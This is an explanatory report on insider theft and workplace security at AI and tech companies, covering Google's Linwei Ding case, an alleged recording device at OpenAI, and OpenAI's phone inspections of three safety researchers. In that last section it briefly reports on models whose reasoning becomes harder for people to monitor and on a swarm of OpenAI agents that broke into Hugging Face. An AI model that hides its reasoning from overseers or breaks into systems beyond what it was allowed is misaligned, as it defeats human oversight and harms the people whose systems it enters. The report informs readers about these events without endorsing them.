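Google used software to monitor and log transfers out of its network, and it kept records of staff uploads to services such as Google Drive. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, told the court that Ding's copying had removed details the software relied on to flag a file, such as a document's author and original folder. Google's tracking software also records six million uploads and downloads a day, according to The Wire China. On his first day Ding uploaded 129 files, or about one event in 46,500 if traffic was similar then.

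Google first became suspicious of Ding because of a separate batch of 66 files, which he uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything. Fuller closed the case. Google still had the logs of the earlier uploads but did not search them for another three weeks.

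Around 29 December, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing in November. Google then searched his network history and found the uploads, about 19 months after the first upload and eight months after the last. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". That criticism is fair for the first batch, but Google questioned Ding about the second within six days.

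Google suspended Ding's network account soon after the tip. At 7.30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he began deleting thousands of PDF files from his laptop, and Google locked the machine half an hour after that. Closing an account, barring someone from the building and disabling a laptop are separate steps, and the delay between them gave Ding time to destroy evidence. FBI agents found the copies in his cloud storage in January 2024.

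### Conviction and sentence

A federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. Ding's lawyers had argued that the documents didn't qualify because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The indictment, however, alleged that Google had limited access to the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work.

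Prosecutors also listed guards, entrance cameras, badge readers and escorts for guests among the reasonable measures Google took to protect its secrets. Door controls can therefore help a company win a trade secrets case even when the thief took the files over the network.

Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains.

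On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the amount as $2,500.

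The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. His prison term is a tenth of the one Chen Li-ming received for photographing TSMC's files, which supports the suspicion that courts punish AI theft less severely than chip theft.

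### What a badge log proves

Google's investigators saw on the entrance video that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. Those days were a Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so the scans would have looked like an ordinary week for someone who worked partly from home. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a company.

She also said it was not uncommon for staff to swipe badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023. Using a badge log to check attendance gives people who would never steal a file a reason to falsify it. This makes the log less useful for security, because an investigator who discovers a borrowed badge can't tell whether its owner was stealing files or just staying home.

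A badge log identifies only the pass. An investigator who uses it to place the owner in the building has to assume that the owner was carrying the pass and went inside. Other records can test those assumptions, but they also have gaps.

| Record | What it showed about Ding | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Badge log | A reader accepted his pass on three days | Who held the pass |
| Entrance video | Another employee held it | What she knew about his reasons |
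| Laptop's internet address | The laptop appeared to be in China | Who was using the laptop |
| Video call on 8 December | Ding himself was on the line | Where he was |

The same weakness could harm an innocent person. If someone had stolen papers from the office on 8 December, the badge log would have made Ding a suspect, although he was on another continent.

### Connecting the pass to a person

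A biometric reader also checks the holder's fingerprint or face, so a borrowed badge is not enough. The standard for US intelligence rooms allows one wrong admission in 10,000 tries. With a reader that met this standard, the intern would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting past it at least once in three attempts.

Biometric readers refuse some legitimate employees, and if a guard then admits them on their badges alone, someone with a borrowed badge can get in the same way. The readers also require staff to give their employer biometric data, which they can't replace if someone steals it.

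A gate that admits one person at a time opens once for each accepted pass and uses sensors to detect a second person. This helps against tailgating but much less against borrowed passes, since the intern could have walked through on Ding's. She would have had more trouble if the site also read passes at the exit and refused entry on any pass already recorded as inside. To register both passes, she would have had to enter and leave on one, then enter again on the other, and the log for each of those days would have shown one pass leaving almost as soon as it arrived.

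A site can also compare its badge log with logins and video without changing its doors, as Google already did. According to the indictment, Google's system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team when someone's account connected from one place and their badge opened a door in another. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China.

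Neither control stopped Ding. He uploaded the 66 files from China, and The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag that his laptop and badge were in different places. At trial, the security team attributed the missed uploads to the volume of logs and the way he copied documents, but neither explains why Google missed the mismatch in locations. The badge scans and login addresses were already in one database, and Google could have compared them without knowing what was in the files.

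### A mismatch that a rule would flag

Fuller's video call with Ding on 8 December shows how such a comparison works. The call began at 9 a.m. in California, 1 a.m. in China, and someone scanned Ding's badge in California the same day. A simple rule divides the distance between two events by the time between them and raises an alarm if the result exceeds an airliner's speed, about 900 kilometres an hour.

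The hour of the scan is not public. If it was 10 a.m. and Ding was in Beijing, about 9,500 kilometres away, he would have had to travel at 9,500 kilometres an hour to take the call and then open the door. The flight alone would take about ten and a half hours, so any scan before about 7.30 p.m. that day would have broken the rule.

The same rule would not have caught the scan on Monday 4 December if the system could compare it only with the upload on Saturday 2 December, because two days is long enough to fly home. The rule needs a login close in time to each scan, so it doesn't work when the employee stays offline. A second rule could flag any day when someone uses a pass to enter the building but the pass owner's laptop never joins the office network. That would probably have flagged all three scans, but also anyone who came in for a meeting without their laptop.

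Location rules also produce false alarms, because an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. A connection through a virtual private network can appear to come from another country. If a company has 100,000 badge entries a day and its location data is badly wrong for one in a thousand of them, the rule will raise 100 false alarms a day.

Each alarm identifies a door and a minute, so a guard can quickly find the video and compare the person in it with the photograph on the badge. At two minutes each, 100 alarms would take a little over three hours. This works only if the footage exists. Google had cameras at most of its building entrances, and the recording from 4 December was still available 25 days later.

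Fuller nearly found the mismatch without any software. He testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office, because the room was very dark and Ding looked dishevelled. If he had checked the badge log at the end of that day, he would have found an entry in Ding's name and had good reason to look at the video.

### The charges against the Ghandali sisters and Mohammadjavad Khosravi

In February 2026 prosecutors accused three more Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, at another technology company. The alleged thefts involved processor security and cryptography, not AI models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

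Prosecutors say Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to a messaging platform, in channels labeled with the defendants' first names, and that Soroor sent others. Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed an affidavit falsely stating that she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders. Four months later, Google accepted Ding's affidavit, which was also false.

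The couple then allegedly switched to photographing computer screens, and over several months they captured hundreds that showed secrets from Google and from Khosravi's employer. The night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen with her phone. Prosecutors say those pictures were opened in Iran on a personal device linked to her.

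Police arrested all three on 19 February 2026, and the court set a hearing for the next day to settle who would represent them. They face up to 10 years in prison on each trade secrets count and up to 20 for obstruction. The law presumes all three innocent.

### What an exit search would have changed

An exit search would not have prevented Ding's theft. On any evening in 2022, guards would have found a laptop that Google had given him and allowed him to take home. A search might have helped on his last morning at the office, when guards told to stop him could have kept the laptop. Security staff didn't collect it from his house until 4 January 2024, six days after Google learned of the Beijing presentation.

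A search at Google's doors also would not have found the files that the Ghandali sisters allegedly sent through the messaging platform. The couple allegedly photographed Google's secrets from copies on their own devices after Samaneh had lost her access, so Google's guards would have had nothing to find by then.

Exit searches at Khosravi's employer could have helped only if someone took the photographs inside its offices. Samaneh didn't work there, so she probably took the 24 pictures somewhere else, of the screen of a computer he was allowed to carry. The company could have prevented that by keeping its secrets off portable computers, as TSMC could have with the file that Ko Yi-ping opened at home. If the couple took any of the earlier photographs at the office, a phone locker at the entrance would have protected the company better than a search at the exit.

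## OpenAI, September 2026: a recording device in a conference room

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, tightened security at its offices in 2025 after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a Financial Times account of the changes. OpenAI installed fingerprint readers and let fewer employees see sensitive information or enter the spaces where staff could discuss it, a practice it called "information tenting". It also cut computers off from the wider internet and blocked outside connections unless they were approved. The internet restrictions probably covered only some of the company's computers, since most staff could hardly work offline, though Wilkins writes as if they applied to all of them.

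Some employees thought the company was still careless. In a November 2026 Reuters report, republished by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages.

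OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. Many of the complaints concern the years before 2025, so the company may have fixed some of the problems. But in July 2026, a year after OpenAI reportedly tightened security, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository.

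The complaints in the Reuters report are about code, documents and software, not doors or meeting rooms, so they give little information about how someone could have hidden a recorder in an executive conference room, as prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer did in September 2026.

### What prosecutors allege

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Between 17 August and 16 September 2026, he allegedly used an employee AI tool to ask where outside partners met OpenAI staff and which meetings were in a particular room that day, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. In September, someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and hiding a recorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

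The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the recorder's installation to about 28 September. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card.

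OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Later that day he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh.

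A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the planting of the recorder to 5 October, which conflicts with the Justice Department's account. The caption probably gives the date of the later visit, because the room had no camera when the recorder was planted.

In an 18 October memorandum asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody, prosecutors said his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also cited notes suggesting that he planned to retrieve the devices before leaving the company. A member of the Saudi royal family had allegedly urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, and he had answered that he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested.

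In late November, Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that prosecutors had found more than 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's personal laptop. He allegedly recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government, and photographed a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company.

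These figures don't fit the dates in the original complaint. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours, and this one yielded no files. If prosecutors are right about the three weeks, the recording began well before the installation they first described, and OpenAI found the device only near the end. It is also unclear how much information OpenAI lost. A prosecutor told the court that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings but that only dozens captured meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

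### The court case and the defence

On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for intercepting oral communications between about 28 September and 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

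Alfozan's lawyers deny that he is a spy. William Pernik, his first lawyer, stressed that the government had charged him under a recording law, not as a foreign agent. Pernik called the allegations out of character and said that Alfozan had booked his flight in advance and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. Alfozan was also due to start two months of parental leave in October, which could innocently explain the trip, though not the one-way ticket. The defence described him in later filings as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

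Prosecutors have also pointed out that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest. David Rizk, another of his lawyers, replied that the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing the prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both of the prosecution's statements can be true, since having the material does not mean that he stole it for someone.

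The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay. Alfozan is presumed innocent unless a jury convicts him.

### What each control contributed

**Room permissions** did little to keep Alfozan out. Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it. But restricting bookings doesn't prevent entry, and he walked in on 5 October. OpenAI may have deliberately left the room accessible by then to see who came back. Press reports on the case don't mention a card or fingerprint reader at the door. Such a device would have recorded each person who opened it, and prosecutors would not have had to rely on footage from outside the room for September.

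Alfozan's questions to the internal AI tool also left a record, but it would have been hard to interpret in advance. Employees look up rooms and calendars all the time. He also had an ordinary reason to ask about Saudi visits, because he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended in September. The questions became suspicious once OpenAI found a recorder in an executive meeting room.

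**Corridor cameras** recorded him near the room in September. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report, gives nearly a dozen occasions, while Kikar HaShabbat gives eight. The footage doesn't show him installing anything, and walking past a meeting room is ordinary. Like the entrance video at Google, it helped only after investigators had a reason to watch it.

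Because the room had no camera, prosecutors have to prove the installation from circumstantial evidence. Leaving one out was still defensible, since a camera in an executive conference room could film whiteboards and documents, and its recordings would be worth stealing. A camera outside, pointed at the door, would show who went in and when without recording the meeting.

The most direct evidence came from a camera OpenAI added later, because whoever planted the recorder had a reason to return to it. The camera filmed a man looking behind a television, exactly where the recorder had been. The footage doesn't prove that he planted it, but he had no business in the room.

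Finding the device made the rest possible. Antena 3 attributes the discovery to a routine check. World Journal also describes a security check of the room but credits the police, while the Justice Department credits OpenAI staff. Nobody appears to have suspected Alfozan before the device was found.

OpenAI said in a statement that it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reproduces part of the statement. The company didn't explain how it had used the models, and it did not answer the Los Angeles Times's request for more information. The models would have been more useful if they identified Alfozan before 5 October, because they could then have helped security staff decide whom to watch. After that date, staff already had the film and a bag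 containing his wallet and identification.

The company's word "sophisticated" is also open to doubt, because the recorder was a model that anyone could buy for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times. A site that expects only foreign intelligence services to plant listening devices would therefore miss a much larger group of people who could do so.

### Getting a recorder in and the recordings out

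The thieves at Google and the chip makers took out something that was already inside, but someone who plants a recorder has to bring it in first. The recorder holds nothing secret at that point, so guards at the entrance can only look for the device itself. The person later has to come back and carry out the stolen conversations on its memory card. If they are encrypted, a guard who put the card in a reader would learn nothing from it.

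The site therefore has a chance to notice when the recorder comes through the entrance, while it is in the room, when someone returns to it, and when the card leaves through the exit. Some of the chatbot questions were about remote access, which would make it unnecessary to return or carry the card out. But prosecutors have described stored recordings and have not publicly said that anyone listened from outside.

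Neither the Justice Department nor the press reports mention a check of Alfozan's bag when he entered or left the building. The only bag search they describe is of the unattended bag inside the offices on 5 October. Phone inspections, like those OpenAI carried out on three researchers the same month, would not have found a recorder behind a television, although prosecutors say Alfozan's phone held a picture of another recorder.

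A bag check would have helped only if OpenAI had a rule against such devices. Alfozan evidently had a phone in the office, since prosecutors say he photographed equipment in its meeting rooms. Where staff may carry phones and laptops, a guard would have little reason to stop an engineer found carrying a small electronic board. SCIFs solve this by banning nearly all personal electronics, which would be much harder in an open research office.

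Suppose a site did ban recorders, and guards searched one person in ten. Someone who carried a recorder or card past them twice a day for 15 working days would pass 30 times. If each search had an 80 per cent chance of finding the item, guards would have a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once. For something the size of a thumb, a detection rate of 20 per cent might be more realistic, and the guards' chance would fall to 45 per cent. Over only six passes, it would be 39 per cent at the higher detection rate and 11 per cent at the lower one.

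Exit checks would also have to find something as small as a memory card. At 16 kilobits per second, 160 hours of speech takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, a small fraction of an ordinary card's capacity. Listening to it all would take one person 20 eight-hour days, but software makes that unnecessary. Prosecutors say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and content, according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the local news site Focal News.

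### How often to search the room

Someone can take a stolen file out of a building in seconds, but a recorder has to stay in the room while it records. Security staff can therefore search the room instead of everyone who uses the building, which protects people's privacy, and they can start without knowing who is responsible.

How much a recorder captures depends on how often the room is searched. If someone plants one at a random time and never retrieves it, it stays for half the interval between searches on average, provided every search is certain to find it. If each search has only a 50% chance of finding it, the average stay is three times as long.

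| Time between searches | Average stay if every search succeeds | Average stay if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Half a day | 1.5 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| One year | About 6 months | About 18 months |

By this arithmetic, a recorder that ran for three weeks would be unsurprising at a site that searched once a month. OpenAI has not said how often it checked its rooms.

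Electronic detectors would not add much in a meeting room. A radio detector would miss a recorder that only stores sound, and a junction detector would respond to the television's own electronics. A person who looks behind the screen and knows what should be there is probably more reliable. Staff can make this check easier by photographing the back of each television when a technician installs it, blocking unused ports and removing equipment the room doesn't need.

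The main drawback of searching rooms is the time it takes. At ten minutes a room, 100 meeting rooms would take nearly 17 hours, which is manageable once a week but would need at least two full-time staff if done daily. Searching five executive rooms would take 50 minutes a day. But prosecutors say Alfozan had pictures of equipment in several rooms and had left a second recorder in a bag in another room, and OpenAI says he planned to put devices elsewhere in the building. A site that searched only a few rooms daily would have to keep its confidential conversations in those rooms, and researchers who discuss their work at their desks or over lunch would not be protected.

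## OpenAI, September 2026: the inspection of three researchers' phones

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team was investigating a leak, separate from an engineer's alleged recording of meetings in the company's executive conference room that month. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a week later. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

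This was an investigation into a particular leak, not routine exit screening. The security team chose whom to question and asked about particular chats. No guard stopped the researchers at a door, and the Journal doesn't describe any general inspection of employees' phones.

### The leak OpenAI was investigating

Many recent AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs that a model is trying to do something it shouldn't. In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI has since redesigned its models to think for longer before writing each piece of text, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less reasoning for people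 to read.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others.

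According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models with hidden reasoning.

Balesni and Korbak both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni was promoting a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says the company authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to examine how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack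 and on Signal.

Security officers examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

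### OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' answers

The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, and none in writing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with an outsider through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
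| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

Korbak and Balesni add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. Wang says the executive's inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason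 for the firings. She also said the company didn't object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. That implies it objected to something else Wang did, which it hasn't explained.

The Indian Express (2026) reproduces the company's fullest statement, dated 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising safety concerns, and said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private.

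The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had denied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were the source of The Information's article. According to Financial Express, they described the Hugging Face inquiry in their letter as unprecedented, with internal policies taking shape during it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

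Korbak says he used Signal with Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it wasn't an approved channel. But using an unapproved channel is a different offence from leaking a secret. OpenAI has publicly accused the three of mishandling information, but it has not publicly identified any of them as The Information's source.

Outsiders can't settle the rest because OpenAI has published neither the policies it relied on nor its findings. Understanding AI notes that a company that had fired people for speaking up would have strong reasons not to admit it. A company with good evidence might also keep quiet, to protect the secret or the witnesses, or to prepare for a lawsuit. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a fair reason to want proof, but it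 isn't evidence of what happened in September.

The researchers aren't sure why OpenAI fired them. Balesni wrote that he believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press (2026). He later said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports.

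### Four depths of phone inspection

The Journal's account doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's security officers copied anything from the phones. A quick look would have been enough to see that disappearing messages were turned on, because Signal shows that setting in the chat. Deeper inspections show more, but they need more cooperation or better tools. They also take longer, and how long varies with the phone.

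| Depth | What it can show | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look through the unlocked phone | Whatever appears on the screen, such as chats, photographs and settings | Minutes | The owner to unlock it |
| Check by management software | Security settings, software version and the apps the employer installed | Seconds | The owner to have enrolled the phone beforehand |
| Copy of user data | Contacts, call lists, photographs and the messages of some apps | One to several hours | An unlocked phone and a computer to receive the copy |
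| Full forensic extraction | App databases, system logs and traces of some deleted items | Hours to copy, days to study | Specialist tools, a trained examiner and usually the passcode |

In a **look**, the examiner operates the phone by hand and photographs the screen. It is the least technical method in NIST's 2014 guide to mobile device forensics. It is quick, but it depends on the examiner's choice of what to open, and it can alter the evidence, for example by marking a message as read. Scrolling to one chat also shows the examiner the names of other people the owner writes to.

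Management software reveals much less. On an employee's own phone, it usually separates work apps from personal ones and shows the employer only the work side. The employer can confirm that the phone has a passcode or that a camera lock is on, but can't read private chats, so the software would have been no use in OpenAI's leak inquiry.

Examiners can search a copy of a phone's user data by name, date or keyword without the owner present. Copying time depends on how much the phone holds. Copying 128 gigabytes at 35 megabytes a second takes about an hour, before any review. Some messaging apps keep their contents out of ordinary copies, so the copy could lack the chats that prompted the inquiry.

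**Forensic extraction** goes further, and police laboratories use it in serious cases. NIST tests the tools by loading known data on to phones, running the tool and comparing the extracted data with the original. Its reports list the results by phone and type of data. A tool that recovers every contact may recover only part of the data from a social media app.

NIST tested two of the most invasive techniques in a study published in 2020. One reads a phone's memory through test points on the circuit board, and the other removes the memory chips. Researchers loaded data onto 10 popular phone models, extracted it, and ran eight software tools to interpret it. Both techniques extracted the data without altering it, but the tools differed in how well they interpreted it, especially the data from social media apps, so a tool's failure to report a message doesn't prove that the message was never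 there. The study didn't cover decryption, and an examiner who used either technique on an encrypted phone would still need the key.

### How often border officers search phones

US Customs and Border Protection has far more power to inspect phones than an employer does. It reported searching 47,047 devices in the year to September 2024, when it processed about 420 million travellers, or roughly one device for every 9,000 people. Officers went through 42,725 of the devices by hand and connected equipment to the other 4,322 to copy or analyse their contents.

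The agency's 2018 directive allows the deeper kind of search only with reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern, and with a senior manager's approval. Officers may also hold a locked phone, ordinarily for up to five days, to try to examine it. OpenAI could not lawfully have kept the researchers' phones against their will. An employer has to ask for a phone, although an employee who expects to be fired for refusing may not feel free to say no.

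The ratio of about ten manual searches to one deep search seems a reasonable guide for a company too. Deep inspection makes sense when there is a specific suspicion about someone, but it is far too slow and intrusive for screening everyone at the door. At an hour per phone, copying every phone each day at a site of 3,000 people would take 375 examiners working eight-hour days.

### What no inspection can establish

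Even a perfect extraction covers only one device at one moment. If the owner sent a file a month earlier and then erased it, the phone may hold no trace. The recipient would still have the file, but the company can't inspect the recipient's phone.

The file may also never have been on that phone. An employee could have another phone at home, and if she brought it to work, the tests in airports and prisons suggest that guards would often fail to find it. The examiner cannot read content encrypted under a key he lacks. The recorder at OpenAI posed that problem, and so can an archive or app on a phone if it has a separate password.

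Missing messages are the hardest to interpret. An examiner who finds a chat set to delete itself can tell that the owner or the other person in the chat chose that setting, but not what the messages were about. Korbak told the Journal that people in Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic good security. OpenAI might answer that people discussing its secrets should keep a record it can check.

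How strongly the use of disappearing messages suggests that someone is a leaker depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose investigators put the chance that a particular employee is the leaker at 5 per cent, and 90 per cent of leakers use disappearing messages. Finding the setting on that employee's phone would raise the chance to about 9 per cent if half of innocent staff use it, and to about 49 per cent if 1 in 20 do. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning means a company can't treat the setting as suspicious without knowing how common it is among colleagues in similar jobs.

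Missing messages can't clear anyone either. If Korbak's chats with Greenblatt were entirely proper, he can no longer prove it by showing them.

OpenAI's own records could be better evidence than the phones. It has its Slack messages and may have logs of who opened documents about Astra's design, like the logs that exposed the thefts at TSMC. Such logs help most when few people have access, so the staff complaints about OpenAI's shared code repository are relevant. If hundreds of people could have described the technique, the three whose jobs involved talking to outside researchers would stand out for reasons unrelated to the leak.

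### Whether staff must be paid while guards search them

US federal law doesn't require employers to pay staff for time spent in a routine exit search. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), warehouse workers who packed Amazon orders in Nevada sought pay for the roughly 25 minutes a day they said they spent waiting for and going through anti-theft screening after their shifts. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. Federal law requires pay for activities after the main work of the day only if they are "integral and indispensable" to that work, and the Court reasoned that the company hired them to pack goods, not to go through security.

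California is stricter. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), Apple shop staff had to clock out and then let a manager or guard check their bags and personal Apple devices, matching serial numbers to a card that listed what each person owned. They estimated that this usually took 5 to 20 minutes and sometimes as long as 45. Apple argued that staff could avoid the search by leaving their bags and iPhones at home. California's Supreme Court rejected this, noting that Apple's chief executive had said people wouldn't think of leaving home without their iPhones. It held that the staff were under Apple's control during the search and that Apple owed them wages for the time. Apple later settled for about $30 million.

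The *Frlekin* decision would apply directly to hourly staff at a Californian AI company, such as receptionists and technicians. Most researchers are probably on salaries that don't change with their hours, so the company would mainly lose work and goodwill by searching them.

### A hundred hours a day

Searching 3,000 people for two minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time a day. Over 250 working days that is 25,000 hours, or the working time of about 12 people. At $100 an hour it would cost $2.5 million a year, and AI researchers earn far more than $100 an hour.

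The searches also take 100 hours of guards' time a day. Most people go home at about the same time, which makes staffing harder. If all 3,000 left evenly over two hours, the site would need 50 guards searching at once to avoid a queue. With 25 guards, the last people to reach the checkpoint would wait about two hours.

In two minutes, a guard could look in a bag and perhaps glance at a phone's recent photographs, but couldn't read its messages or find a hidden folder. Searching one person in ten at random would cut total search time to 10 hours a day but would miss most single-trip thefts.

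A leak inquiry takes much less staff time than universal exit searches. If OpenAI's investigators had spent a full day on each of 10 employees, they would have used about 80 hours, less than one day of universal searches requires. Inquiries like this one will therefore tempt companies that would never pay for exit searches. The main drawback of such inquiries is their effect on the people questioned and their colleagues.

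### When an employer may ask to see private messages

California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private companies as well as the state. Courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the company's reason for it.

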